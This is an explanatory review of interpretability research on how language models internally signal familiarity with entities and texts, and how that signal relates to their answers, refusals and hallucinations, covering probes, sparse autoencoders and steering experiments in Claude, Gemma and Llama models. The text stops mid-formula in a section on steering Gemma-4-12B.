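# Internal familiarity signals in language models and what the models say they recognize

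## What separates an inner signal of familiarity from a claim to recognize something?

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Most of what it can state about people, places and works comes from that writing. As the model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which differ between entities or texts that appeared in its training data and those that did not. This difference is a familiarity signal. A verbal claim is what the model writes when a user asks whether it knows a person or has seen a passage before. The signal and the claim often don't match. This mismatch matters for hallucination (fluent answers that are false or have no basis in what the model learned) and for disputes over whether a developer trained a model on a particular text.

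When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". When the user asks the same about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it apologizes and declines to name a sport. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced both answers through the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found features for known entities that suppress a default refusal. Jordan's name activates these features, but Batkin's does not.

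In this pair the model's words match its activations, but changing the prompt's format is enough to make them differ. If the prompt is only "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting of a conversation, the same model continues with pickleball and a short description of the game, though it has no more information about Batkin than before. Training for the assistant role taught it to decline in a conversation, but outside one it guesses a plausible sport. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

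### How text passes through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and turns each token into a vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that many studies of familiarity use, each vector has 2,304 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 26 in that model. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already there:

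new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. At the token "Jordan", it at first encodes only that word. Attention then brings in information from the previous token, "Michael", and after some layers the vector can represent the athlete rather than a common surname. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that early attention in Gemma 2 merges an entity's name into its last token, and later layers carry facts about the entity from there to the end of the prompt. Researchers therefore usually look for the familiarity signal at the last token of a name.

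In the readout after the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A property can be present in the residual stream but change these scores too little to affect which tokens the model writes.

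### Three tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. A researcher runs the model on names labeled, say, "known" or "unknown", records the vector h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for known names and low for unknown ones. The researcher then tests whether the same weights sort names not used in the fitting. If they do, this shows that the property is available in the activations in a simple form.

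Probe results are easy to overinterpret. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the main objections, including that a probe may have memorized its training examples. A standard check is to retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels. If it still does well, its original accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with familiarity, such as odd spelling, which is common in invented names.

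AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. Suppose a probe scores five known names and five unknown ones, and their order from highest score to lowest is known, known, known, unknown, known, unknown, known, unknown, unknown, unknown. There are 25 ways to pair a known name with an unknown one, and AUROC is the fraction of those pairs in which the known name scores higher. The top three known names each outrank all five unknown names, the fourth outranks four, and the fifth outranks three. That makes 22 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

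AUROC describes the whole ranking but doesn't set a cutoff. In the example, a cutoff after the third name includes three of the five known names and no unknown ones, while a cutoff after the seventh includes all five known names but also two unknown ones. Results on real models are often weaker. Ferrando and colleagues tested one small chat model, and the best general signal of coming errors they found separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732.

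A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of learned directions, using only a few directions for any one vector:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant, with almost every a equal to zero

Each direction d, together with its strength a, is a latent. Researchers name a latent after looking at the texts that activate it. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and other known entities, while another is active on the made-up title "Turquoise Submarine". This suggests that the model has a reusable component for familiarity across songs, films, cities and athletes, although the SAE was not trained to find one. The name is still an interpretation, however. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and notes that SAE latents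 do not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading properties.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. A researcher picks a direction v, which may come from a probe, an SAE latent or the difference between the average activations of two groups, and adds α·v to the activation h, where α sets the strength. If the output shifts in the expected way, and random directions of the same size do not shift it, the direction has a causal influence on the output. Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with their latent for unknown entities and raised its refusal rate to nearly 100%. The vector they added was about twice the size of the residual stream vector. Steering this strong shows that the direction can cause refusals, but the model may never use it so strongly in ordinary operation, and adding such a large vector can also disturb several features at once.

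### Why decoding a property does not prove that the model uses it

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a tiny network that adds three numbers to show that a network can hold information its output doesn't depend on. The network's middle layer has three units, which hold the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. The output copies only the second unit, so erasing the first wouldn't change the output, even though a probe can read the sum of 2 and 3 from it perfectly.

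Real models show a milder version of this. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe for truth and falsehood in Gemma 2 9B into SAE latents, then removed groups of latents and counted how often the model's True or False answer flipped. Removing latents that matter to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing latents that only the probe weights heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team chose the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared latents and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe-only latents therefore have some effect on the answer, but a latent's weight in the probe is a poor guide to its influence.

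The gap between the inner signal and what the model says can be wider for entities. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.0. Yet when the team steered the model with the average difference between the sets' activations, it refused less and fabricated more. Part of the perfect score may come from how the names are spelled, since the size of a name's input vector, before any layer had run, already sorted them with 83% accuracy. But one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which odd spelling cannot easily explain.

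Amplifying an SAE latent for unrecognized names did not raise refusals in this experiment either, whereas Ferrando's team produced near-total refusal in the same model. The two groups used different latents. Ferrando's team found the best ones in the middle layers, while Galeone and colleagues took theirs from layer 22 of 26. A failure to raise refusals by steering along one direction therefore does not show that the model makes no use of familiarity. Decoding can also understate causal influence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models in which some positions influence the model's count of objects, although a probe can read the count from them only weakly.

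*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats probes as evidence that a model's activations contain a property, but not that the model acts on it. Explaining a model's refusals requires evidence that it acts on the property, but detecting whether it has seen a text does not. A trace the model never uses is enough for detection, as long as it comes from the text itself and not from something correlated with the text.

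### Five things that are easily confused

Everyday talk of a model "knowing" something runs together five properties. Different evidence settles each of them.

| Property | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The model met the name in training | A search of the training data for the name |
| It can recall facts about the entity | Several questions about the entity |
| A given answer is correct | The facts of that one question |
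| This exact text was in the training data | The training data, and a rule for what counts as the same text |
| The model claims to recognize it | The words the model writes |

A name can appear in a model's training data without the model being able to give correct facts about it. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, summarizes earlier research finding that models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in the training data. Most experiments on familiarity do not search the training data. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded the cases in between. Their "unknown" group can therefore include names that appeared many times in the training data.

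A model can recall some facts about a person and still answer the next question about them incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku links Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher, with deep learning, but when asked for one of his papers, it names a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declines to name a paper.

A correct answer does not show that the exact text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted these passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, but the new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data or followed a predictable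 pattern, such as counting. When the team also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. Whether a text counts as being in the training data therefore depends partly on how much overlap is required.

A model can also be trained on a text without claiming to recognize it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) added chosen documents to the training data of an open model, OLMo 2 1B, so they knew from the start that each one was included. They found that documents vary too much for the model's behaviour to show, in many individual cases, whether a document was in the training data. If a user asked the model whether it had been trained on one of the added documents, "no" would be the wrong answer, but training to predict the next token does nothing to prevent it.

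Models also claim to recognize things they know little or nothing about. When Ferrando's team asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well a panel of models recognizes names, and reports that some models decline when a name is obscure while others always produce a confident biography. Models don't reliably report on their own activations either. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in the activations of Claude models. The models could sometimes notice and name the concepts, but he calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

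What a model says is sometimes a better guide to what it recognizes. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model had to complete an answer on whether an entity was real or fictional, and it gave "real" an average probability of 0.946 for real entities and 0.008 for invented ones. But a model can also be familiar with things that aren't real. Cities from novels and games have probably appeared in training data, as *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so a model may recognize one and rightly call it fictional.

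### The membership question

Membership inference means using a model to judge whether a given text was in its training data. The usual tests measure how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that training makes familiar sentences easier to predict. Earlier studies cited in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found that most of these tests barely beat chance on large language models, and that detectors of memorized text do little better than chance on sequences that occur only once in the training data.

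Those tests use the model's predictions, which come after the readout, and a direct question uses the model's verbal answer. The hidden states before the readout may contain more information, so the inner signal might help judge whether a text was in the training data even when the verbal claim does not. Detecting a familiar name or subject is not enough, because a new article about Michael Jordan also contains a familiar name. The signal would have to separate texts that were in the training data from equally familiar-looking texts that were not, and do so better than a blind baseline, which is a classifier that guesses from a text's date, source and style without access to the model.

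## How do researchers find a signal that a model knows an entity?

To find a familiarity signal, researchers ask a model questions about many entities, score each entity by how many answers are right, and search the model's activations at each entity's name for a pattern that correlates with the scores. If the pattern also holds for entities that weren't used in the search, researchers can use it to estimate how much the model knows about an entity without asking it questions.

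### Estimating knowledge from a name alone

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used a probe called KEEN to find a signal that a model knows an entity. They took 3,472 entities from a set of trivia questions and used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to write roughly five questions about each. A model's score for an entity was the share of those questions it answered correctly. Pythia 12B, an open model, scored 0.67 for George Washington.

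The pair then gave the model only the words "This document describes George Washington" and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the name, in three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model. They scaled and averaged the three vectors into one vector z, and fitted weights θ so that the following formula came close to the measured score:

predicted score = σ(θ·z)

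The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model doesn't generate any text, so an estimate for a new entity takes only a single pass through the model.

For entities left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. At 0.68, the prediction accounts for a little under half of the variation between entities. Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of fame, had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.32. Page views did better in another test, predicting how many claims in a model's biography of a person would be true. For the model Vicuna 13B, page views on a logarithmic scale had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.66 for KEEN.

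A training experiment gives better evidence that KEEN follows the model's knowledge and not just an entity's fame. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about a single entity, and repeated this for 20 entities. Each entity was as famous as before, but the model's accuracy on it rose by 0.16 on average, and the entity's KEEN score rose by 0.18 with the same probe weights.

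The extra training also made the model worse at questions about other entities, but those entities' KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers copied the activations at the name from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned to about its old level. The probe was not simply wrong about these entities, because the facts were still in the activations, but the later layers had stopped passing them on to the answer.

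KEEN may partly measure what kind of thing an entity is. Gottesman and Geva multiplied the activations at each name by the readout matrix to see which tokens the activations favoured. In Pythia 12B, activations that favoured "Senator" or "Players" raised the predicted score, and activations that favoured fragments such as "lys" and "imi" lowered it. If a model answers questions about politicians better than average, a probe can improve its estimate just by detecting that a name belongs to a politician. KEEN also gives only one number per entity, so it might predict that 55% of a model's claims about Napoleon will be true, but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

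### Searching for a latent that separates known from unknown

In a study presented at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, Ferrando and colleagues compared known films with unknown films and known cities with unknown cities. A latent that only detects films can't separate two groups of films. The team searched Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models, for a latent that was already active on known entities and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. They did not fit a probe.

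Researchers began with nearly 35,000 entities from Wikidata: 10,895 films, 8,448 songs, 7,904 cities and 7,487 basketball players. For each one, they asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The facts included directors and release dates for films, artists and albums for songs, countries and populations for cities, and birthplaces and teams for players. A program checked each completion against Wikidata, allowing for small spelling differences. The researchers labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got none right, and discarded the rest. They used half of the remaining entities to search for the signal, 10% to choose settings and 40% for testing.

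Next they ran the model on the prompts, took the residual stream at the last token of each name, and split it into SAE latents at every layer. Each latent received a separation score:

separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A latent that is active on every known entity and no unknown one scores 100 percentage points. To find latents for unknown entities, the team instead subtracted the percentage of known entities on which a latent is active from the percentage of unknown ones. The score depends only on whether a latent is active, not on how strongly.

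A latent that scores high on players might respond only to famous athletes and so be no help with cities. The team therefore scored each latent separately on each of the four entity types and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, because such a latent is not specific to entities.

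The table shows how this rule works, with invented numbers. Each cell gives the percentage of known entities minus the percentage of unknown ones.

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score | Active on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 − 3 = 92 | 78 − 10 = 68 | 40 − 28 = 12 | 74 − 12 = 62 | 12 | 0.4% |
| B | 80 − 12 = 68 | 74 − 20 = 54 | 71 − 23 = 48 | 69 − 17 = 52 | 48 | 0.6% |
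| C | 90 − 30 = 60 | 85 − 30 = 55 | 88 − 30 = 58 | 84 − 32 = 52 | 52 | 7% |

The rule selects latent B. Latent A has the highest average score, but it barely separates known cities from unknown ones. Latent C has the highest minimum score, but it is active on too much ordinary text.

In the real models, the best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four entity types were also in the middle layers, while latents in earlier layers were weaker and more specialized. This fits how the model processes a name, since early attention first has to merge the name's parts into its last token.

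The top latent for known entities was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. The top latent for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", the made-up player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men", so an extra letter or a wrong number can be enough to activate it. The team found the same layer pattern in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs that a different group had trained for the Llama model. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or one set of SAEs.

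A search through thousands of latents in every layer will turn up some that happen to fit the entities used in the search, so the latents have to be tested on held-out entities. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two latents for Gemma 2 2B on 800 of these. The layer 13 latent for known entities separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 0.874, averaged over the four types. The layer 15 latent for unknown entities reached 0.745. Both are well above chance, but far below the perfect score that Galeone and colleagues reported for a probe on the same model. That probe had an easier task because it separated real names from invented ones, which can look odd, whereas the Wikidata entities are all real, including those the model doesn't know.

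### Could the latents be tracking something else?

Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. If the latents track what a model knows, the unknown-entity latent should be active on many of these titles and the known-entity latent on few.

| Share of new songs on which the latent is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
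|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for known entities | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Latent for unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |

All three models show the expected difference. A new song can share its title with an older one or with a common phrase, which may explain some of the known-entity latents' activity. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale, and an inactive "unknown" latent doesn't mean that the model knows the song.

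The team also considered a simpler explanation, that the latents only track how predictable a token is. The last word of a famous title is easier to guess from the words before it than the last word of an obscure title. They compared each latent's activation on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given to the token at that position. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.067 across the three models, which the team took as evidence against the explanation.

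This test is weaker than it looks, at least for the known-entity latents. The one in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, so it cannot correlate strongly with a quantity that varies over all tokens. If a latent simply switched on for 0.6% of tokens, and those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than the others, the correlation would still be only about 0.08, close to the 0.067 that the team measured. Predictability may therefore partly explain when this latent is active. It explains the unknown-entity latent in the same model less well, since that correlation was zero to three decimal places, although the team notes that this latent tends to be active on somewhat less predictable tokens.

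Ferrando and colleagues admit that the labels can be wrong, because a model can guess facts about an entity it doesn't know and fail on the few tested facts about one it does. A city's name may hint at its country, and a song's title at its genre. The rule is also uneven across entity types. A film has more chances than a player to reach two correct answers, because the dataset has six kinds of fact for films but only three for players. The team aimed only for a reasonable division of the entities.

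Random labelling errors would blur the difference between the groups, which could make a real signal look weaker but could not create one. Guessable names are a bigger problem, because a latent could respond to the hint in the name. To pass the lowest-score rule, though, it would have to do so for players, films, cities and songs. Dropping the entities with exactly one correct fact makes a signal look stronger, because it removes the hardest cases. The latents would probably separate an unfiltered list of entities less well than the 800 in Che and Li's test.

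SAE latents don't reliably beat simpler methods at reading a property, so an SAE isn't obviously the best tool for this job. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are strongest at discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance. Ferrando's result partly fits that description, because the SAEs had learned a general direction for familiarity without labels, although the team knew what they were looking for and needed labels to find it. Researchers who already have labels and want a practical detector can train a probe directly.

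### Catching invented names as a model writes them

Several members of Ferrando's team took that route in a later study. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. The model produces the names itself, whereas researchers supplied them in the earlier experiments, and a single answer can mix dozens of true and false details.

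The team collected prompts that call for many specifics, such as biographies, accounts of court cases and research summaries with references. After a model answered, Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in the answer, searched the web for each one, and labeled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The team counted the last two labels as hallucinations. An entity also had to be right in its context, so a real person in the wrong role counted as a hallucination. The probe therefore learns to detect errors, which can have causes other than unfamiliarity.

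These labels contain mistakes. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a second check, the team planted 904 false details in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labeling procedure caught 80.6% of them, but it also flagged 15.8% of the correct details.

The simpler of two probes is linear. It reads the residual stream at each token, about 95% of the way through the layers, and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because an average could hide an error in only a few of them. In the phrase "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. The second probe adds LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra trainable weights, to the layers below the probe. The adapters improve detection but also change the model that writes the answers.

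For comparison, the team used three measures of the model's uncertainty. Two come from next-token probabilities. For the third, semantic entropy, the model wrote ten alternative continuations and the team measured how much their meanings differed. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
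| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers and can disappear on short trivia. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one of the next-token measures reached 0.94 on short trivia and the linear probe reached 0.92. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. The mathematics result suggests that the probes detect more than unfamiliar names, since a wrong solution to an equation usually contains no names.

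A probe also works on text that its own model did not write. When the team passed one model's answers through another model and its LoRA probe, AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the value for the probe's own model. The probe therefore doesn't depend on a trace of the writing model's uncertainty. It may instead detect whether the reading model recognizes the names in the text. Every probe did worse on answers from larger models, which would make sense if those answers contain true facts that the reading model never learned. But hallucinated details may also share a style, such as suspiciously exact page numbers, and the comparison methods did not include a blind baseline to show how well style alone predicts hallucination.

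The same study also tested the models' own judgment by quoting a sentence from a model's answer back to it and asking whether the sentence contained a hallucination. On short trivia answers, the replies separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89. On long answers, the AUROC fell to 0.58 to 0.68. Training the models to answer this question helped only marginally.

The probes are still too unreliable for most uses. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities in long factual answers, the LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B catches 72% of the hallucinated ones. On SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a probe's score for a token passed 0.5 and replaced the answer with an admission that it didn't know. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share it answered fell from 76% to 19%. For every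 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to about 9, and correct ones from about 21 to about 10.

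## How does the signal lead a model to answer, refuse or invent?

An external probe can stop a model when it writes an invented name, but the model's own layers may also use familiarity when it answers, declines or invents. To test this, researchers trace which activations influence the first words of an answer, change those activations and check whether the answer changes. Their results support a causal role for familiarity in knowledge refusal, where a model declines because it lacks information rather than for safety reasons. The size of this role in normal operation is less clear, because many of the strongest effects come from very large changes to the activations.

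### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a replacement model, a second network that approximates Claude using 30 million features. These features resemble SAE latents, but they stand in for the computation of the MLP layers instead of describing the activation vector at one layer. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows how features raise or lower one another's activation and the probability of the next token. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested its predictions by changing features in Claude itself.

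The team traced the first token of Claude's apology when asked about Michael Batkin's sport and found two competing pathways. In one, features related to sports make the name of a sport more likely. In the other, a group of "can't answer" features, which are also active when the assistant corrects a user's premise or lacks information, make an apology more likely. The second pathway is stronger here, so Claude apologizes.

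Three influences determine how active the "can't answer" features are:

1. Features that respond to the format of a conversation activate them directly, so they seem to be on by default in any chat.
2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate these, so they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. Features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate these, and on the Jordan question all the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive.

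In this circuit, refusal is on by default, and a familiar name switches it off. This would also explain why Claude guessed pickleball when the prompt had no conversation format. Without that format, the "can't answer" features lose their default input, and little opposes the features that promote naming a sport.

To test the circuit, the team activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin question. Claude then stopped apologizing and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes led Claude to reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

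Other tests fit the circuit less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. Most interventions also needed strengths far above the features' normal activations to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Claude may have other routes from a well-known name to an answer, and these could keep working when the unfamiliar-name features are active.

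### A familiar name without the answer

The same circuit may explain why Claude gave a false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers but refused to name one by Josh Batson. On the Batson question, none of the known-answer features the team had identified were active, and two features for unknown names helped produce the refusal. When the team activated the known-answer features, Claude invented an answer, and the effect grew with stronger activation.

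On the Karpathy question, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered. When the team strongly inhibited the known-answer and known-entity features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually refused. Claude probably made the error because its familiarity with Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal, even though it didn't know the answer. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher.

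The intervention provides causal evidence for this explanation, but it covers only one question about one person, and the inhibition had to be substantial. It doesn't show how often hallucinations arise this way.

### Causing refusals in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues ran a broader test on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. Without steering, the model refused to answer some of them. They then added the latent for unknown entities to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

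Adding the latent for unknown entities produced the near-total refusal described earlier for players, films, cities and songs. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the latent for known entities reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, the team also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, because adding such a large vector could change a model's behaviour whatever it represents.

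A second test removed the unknown-entity direction instead of strengthening it. The team edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

new W = W − W dᵀ d

Here W is the original matrix, with each row a vector it can write, and d is the unknown-entity direction, scaled to length 1. The formula subtracts the part of each row that points along d, so no component can write in that direction. Refusals fell sharply after this edit. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction, because the edit doesn't push activations to extreme values. But it applies to every layer and token, so it also removes anything else the model represents along the same direction.

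### How familiarity changes the retrieval of facts

Familiarity may also affect which facts reach the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head compares a query vector computed at the current position with a key vector computed at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. The key at a name is computed from the residual stream there, so a familiarity signal in that stream can change how much the head copies from the name.

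Ferrando's team measured attention to entity names in two heads that fetch facts for all four entity types, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity latent at the name reduced this attention even for known entities, and adding the known-entity latent increased it. The team repeated the test with a random vector of the same length and with a random SAE latent. Across the model, the change was strongest in heads that fetch facts. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with the unknown-entity latents had a subtler effect.

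The difference in attention between known and unknown names appears without any steering, but that is only a correlation. The steering results suggest that familiarity causes at least part of the difference. If so, an unfamiliar name makes refusal more likely and also reduces how much information about the entity reaches the answer. A model that fails to refuse would then have to rely more on what is typical for that kind of question, as Claude appears to have done in its pickleball answer.

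### Why directions from the base model work in the chat model

The SAEs in these experiments came from the base version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. The team also used the base model to choose the familiarity latents. Yet these latents affected the chat model's refusals, which Google encouraged in later training. Its report on Gemma 2 mentions data that encourages refusals to reduce hallucinations.

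Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this later training, called fine-tuning, reused a mechanism the base model already had. A signal for whether the model has facts about a name is useful for predicting text, since it helps determine what to retrieve. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it can link this existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. The circuit in Claude fits this account, because the conversation format activates refusal and familiarity suppresses it. The steering results are suggestive, but tracking the connection through successive stages of fine-tuning would test the account more directly.

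Galeone and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B hardly changed the angle between a direction for detecting invented entities and a direction for producing refusals. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.1197 in the base model and 0.1200 in the chat model. However, they built both directions from rows of the readout matrix, using typical opening words such as "Unfortunately" and "The". The match therefore shows that fine-tuning hardly changed the relation between those rows, but leaves open how earlier layers connect familiarity to refusal.

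### Does the model use the latent at normal strength?

Che and Li repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B with 400 questions about unknown entities. At the lower end of the published range of strengths, refusals rose from 33% to 79%. They then set the latent for unknown entities to about the 95th percentile of its natural range, only at the last token of the name. On 400 new questions, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

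Next they raised the latent at the same token to the value reached by the published steering, which is higher than any they had observed without steering. Refusals rose by 12 points, compared with 46 in the first test, where the steering also covered the tokens after the name. This suggests that much of the published effect comes from steering the end of the prompt rather than the name.

In another test, Che and Li swapped naturally occurring values of the latent between matched questions, such as the same question about a known film and an unknown one. They copied the value from the unknown-film question into the known-film question and measured how much of the usual difference in refusals this produced. They then copied the value the other way and measured how much of the difference disappeared. They also tried this with the average difference between the activations of known and unknown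 entities, which can capture information spread over many latents.

| What they swapped | Share of the refusal gap produced | Share of the refusal gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Across 148 matched pairs, Gemma declined questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Copying the unknown-entity latent into the questions about known entities raised refusals by only about 3 points. None of the four individual latent effects was clearly different from zero. The swaps can detect strong effects. When Che and Li applied them to a set of features for grammatical number in a much smaller model, both shares were about 0.95.

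The average differences have larger effects, which suggests that familiarity influences refusal but that a single latent captures only a small part of it. In Llama, copying the average difference from an unknown entity is nearly enough to produce the usual refusals, but removing it at the name has little effect, perhaps because other layers or tokens carry the same information. Removing it has a larger effect in Gemma, but copying it is not enough to produce the usual refusals.

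A test with abbreviations gave a similar result for correct answers. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias such as "BFP4F". Copying the full residual stream vector from the common name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity latent changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The vector at the name therefore contains information that improves the answers, but this latent doesn't account for the improvement.

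These results seem to conflict with the drop in refusals after Ferrando's team erased the unknown-entity direction from the weights. The scope of the edits may explain the difference, since removing a direction in one place can do little even when removing it everywhere has a large effect. Che and Li found this with a separate direction for refusing instructions. Removing it at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

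### Steering Gemma 4 in both directions

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered a newer and larger model, Gemma-4-12B. He also compared the largest model he had from each of four families. All four carried a signal that separated real entities from invented ones, but only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer, so a familiarity signal alone is not enough to produce refusals.

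The experiment used short questions in Polish asking who an athlete was. The athletes came from three groups of 42: well-known, obscure but real, and invented. Brzezinka took activations at the last token of each question in layer 30 and subtracted the average for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the well-known ones. He scaled this familiarity direction, d, to length 1 and added it to the residual stream h:

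new h = h + α · (‖h‖ / √3840) · d

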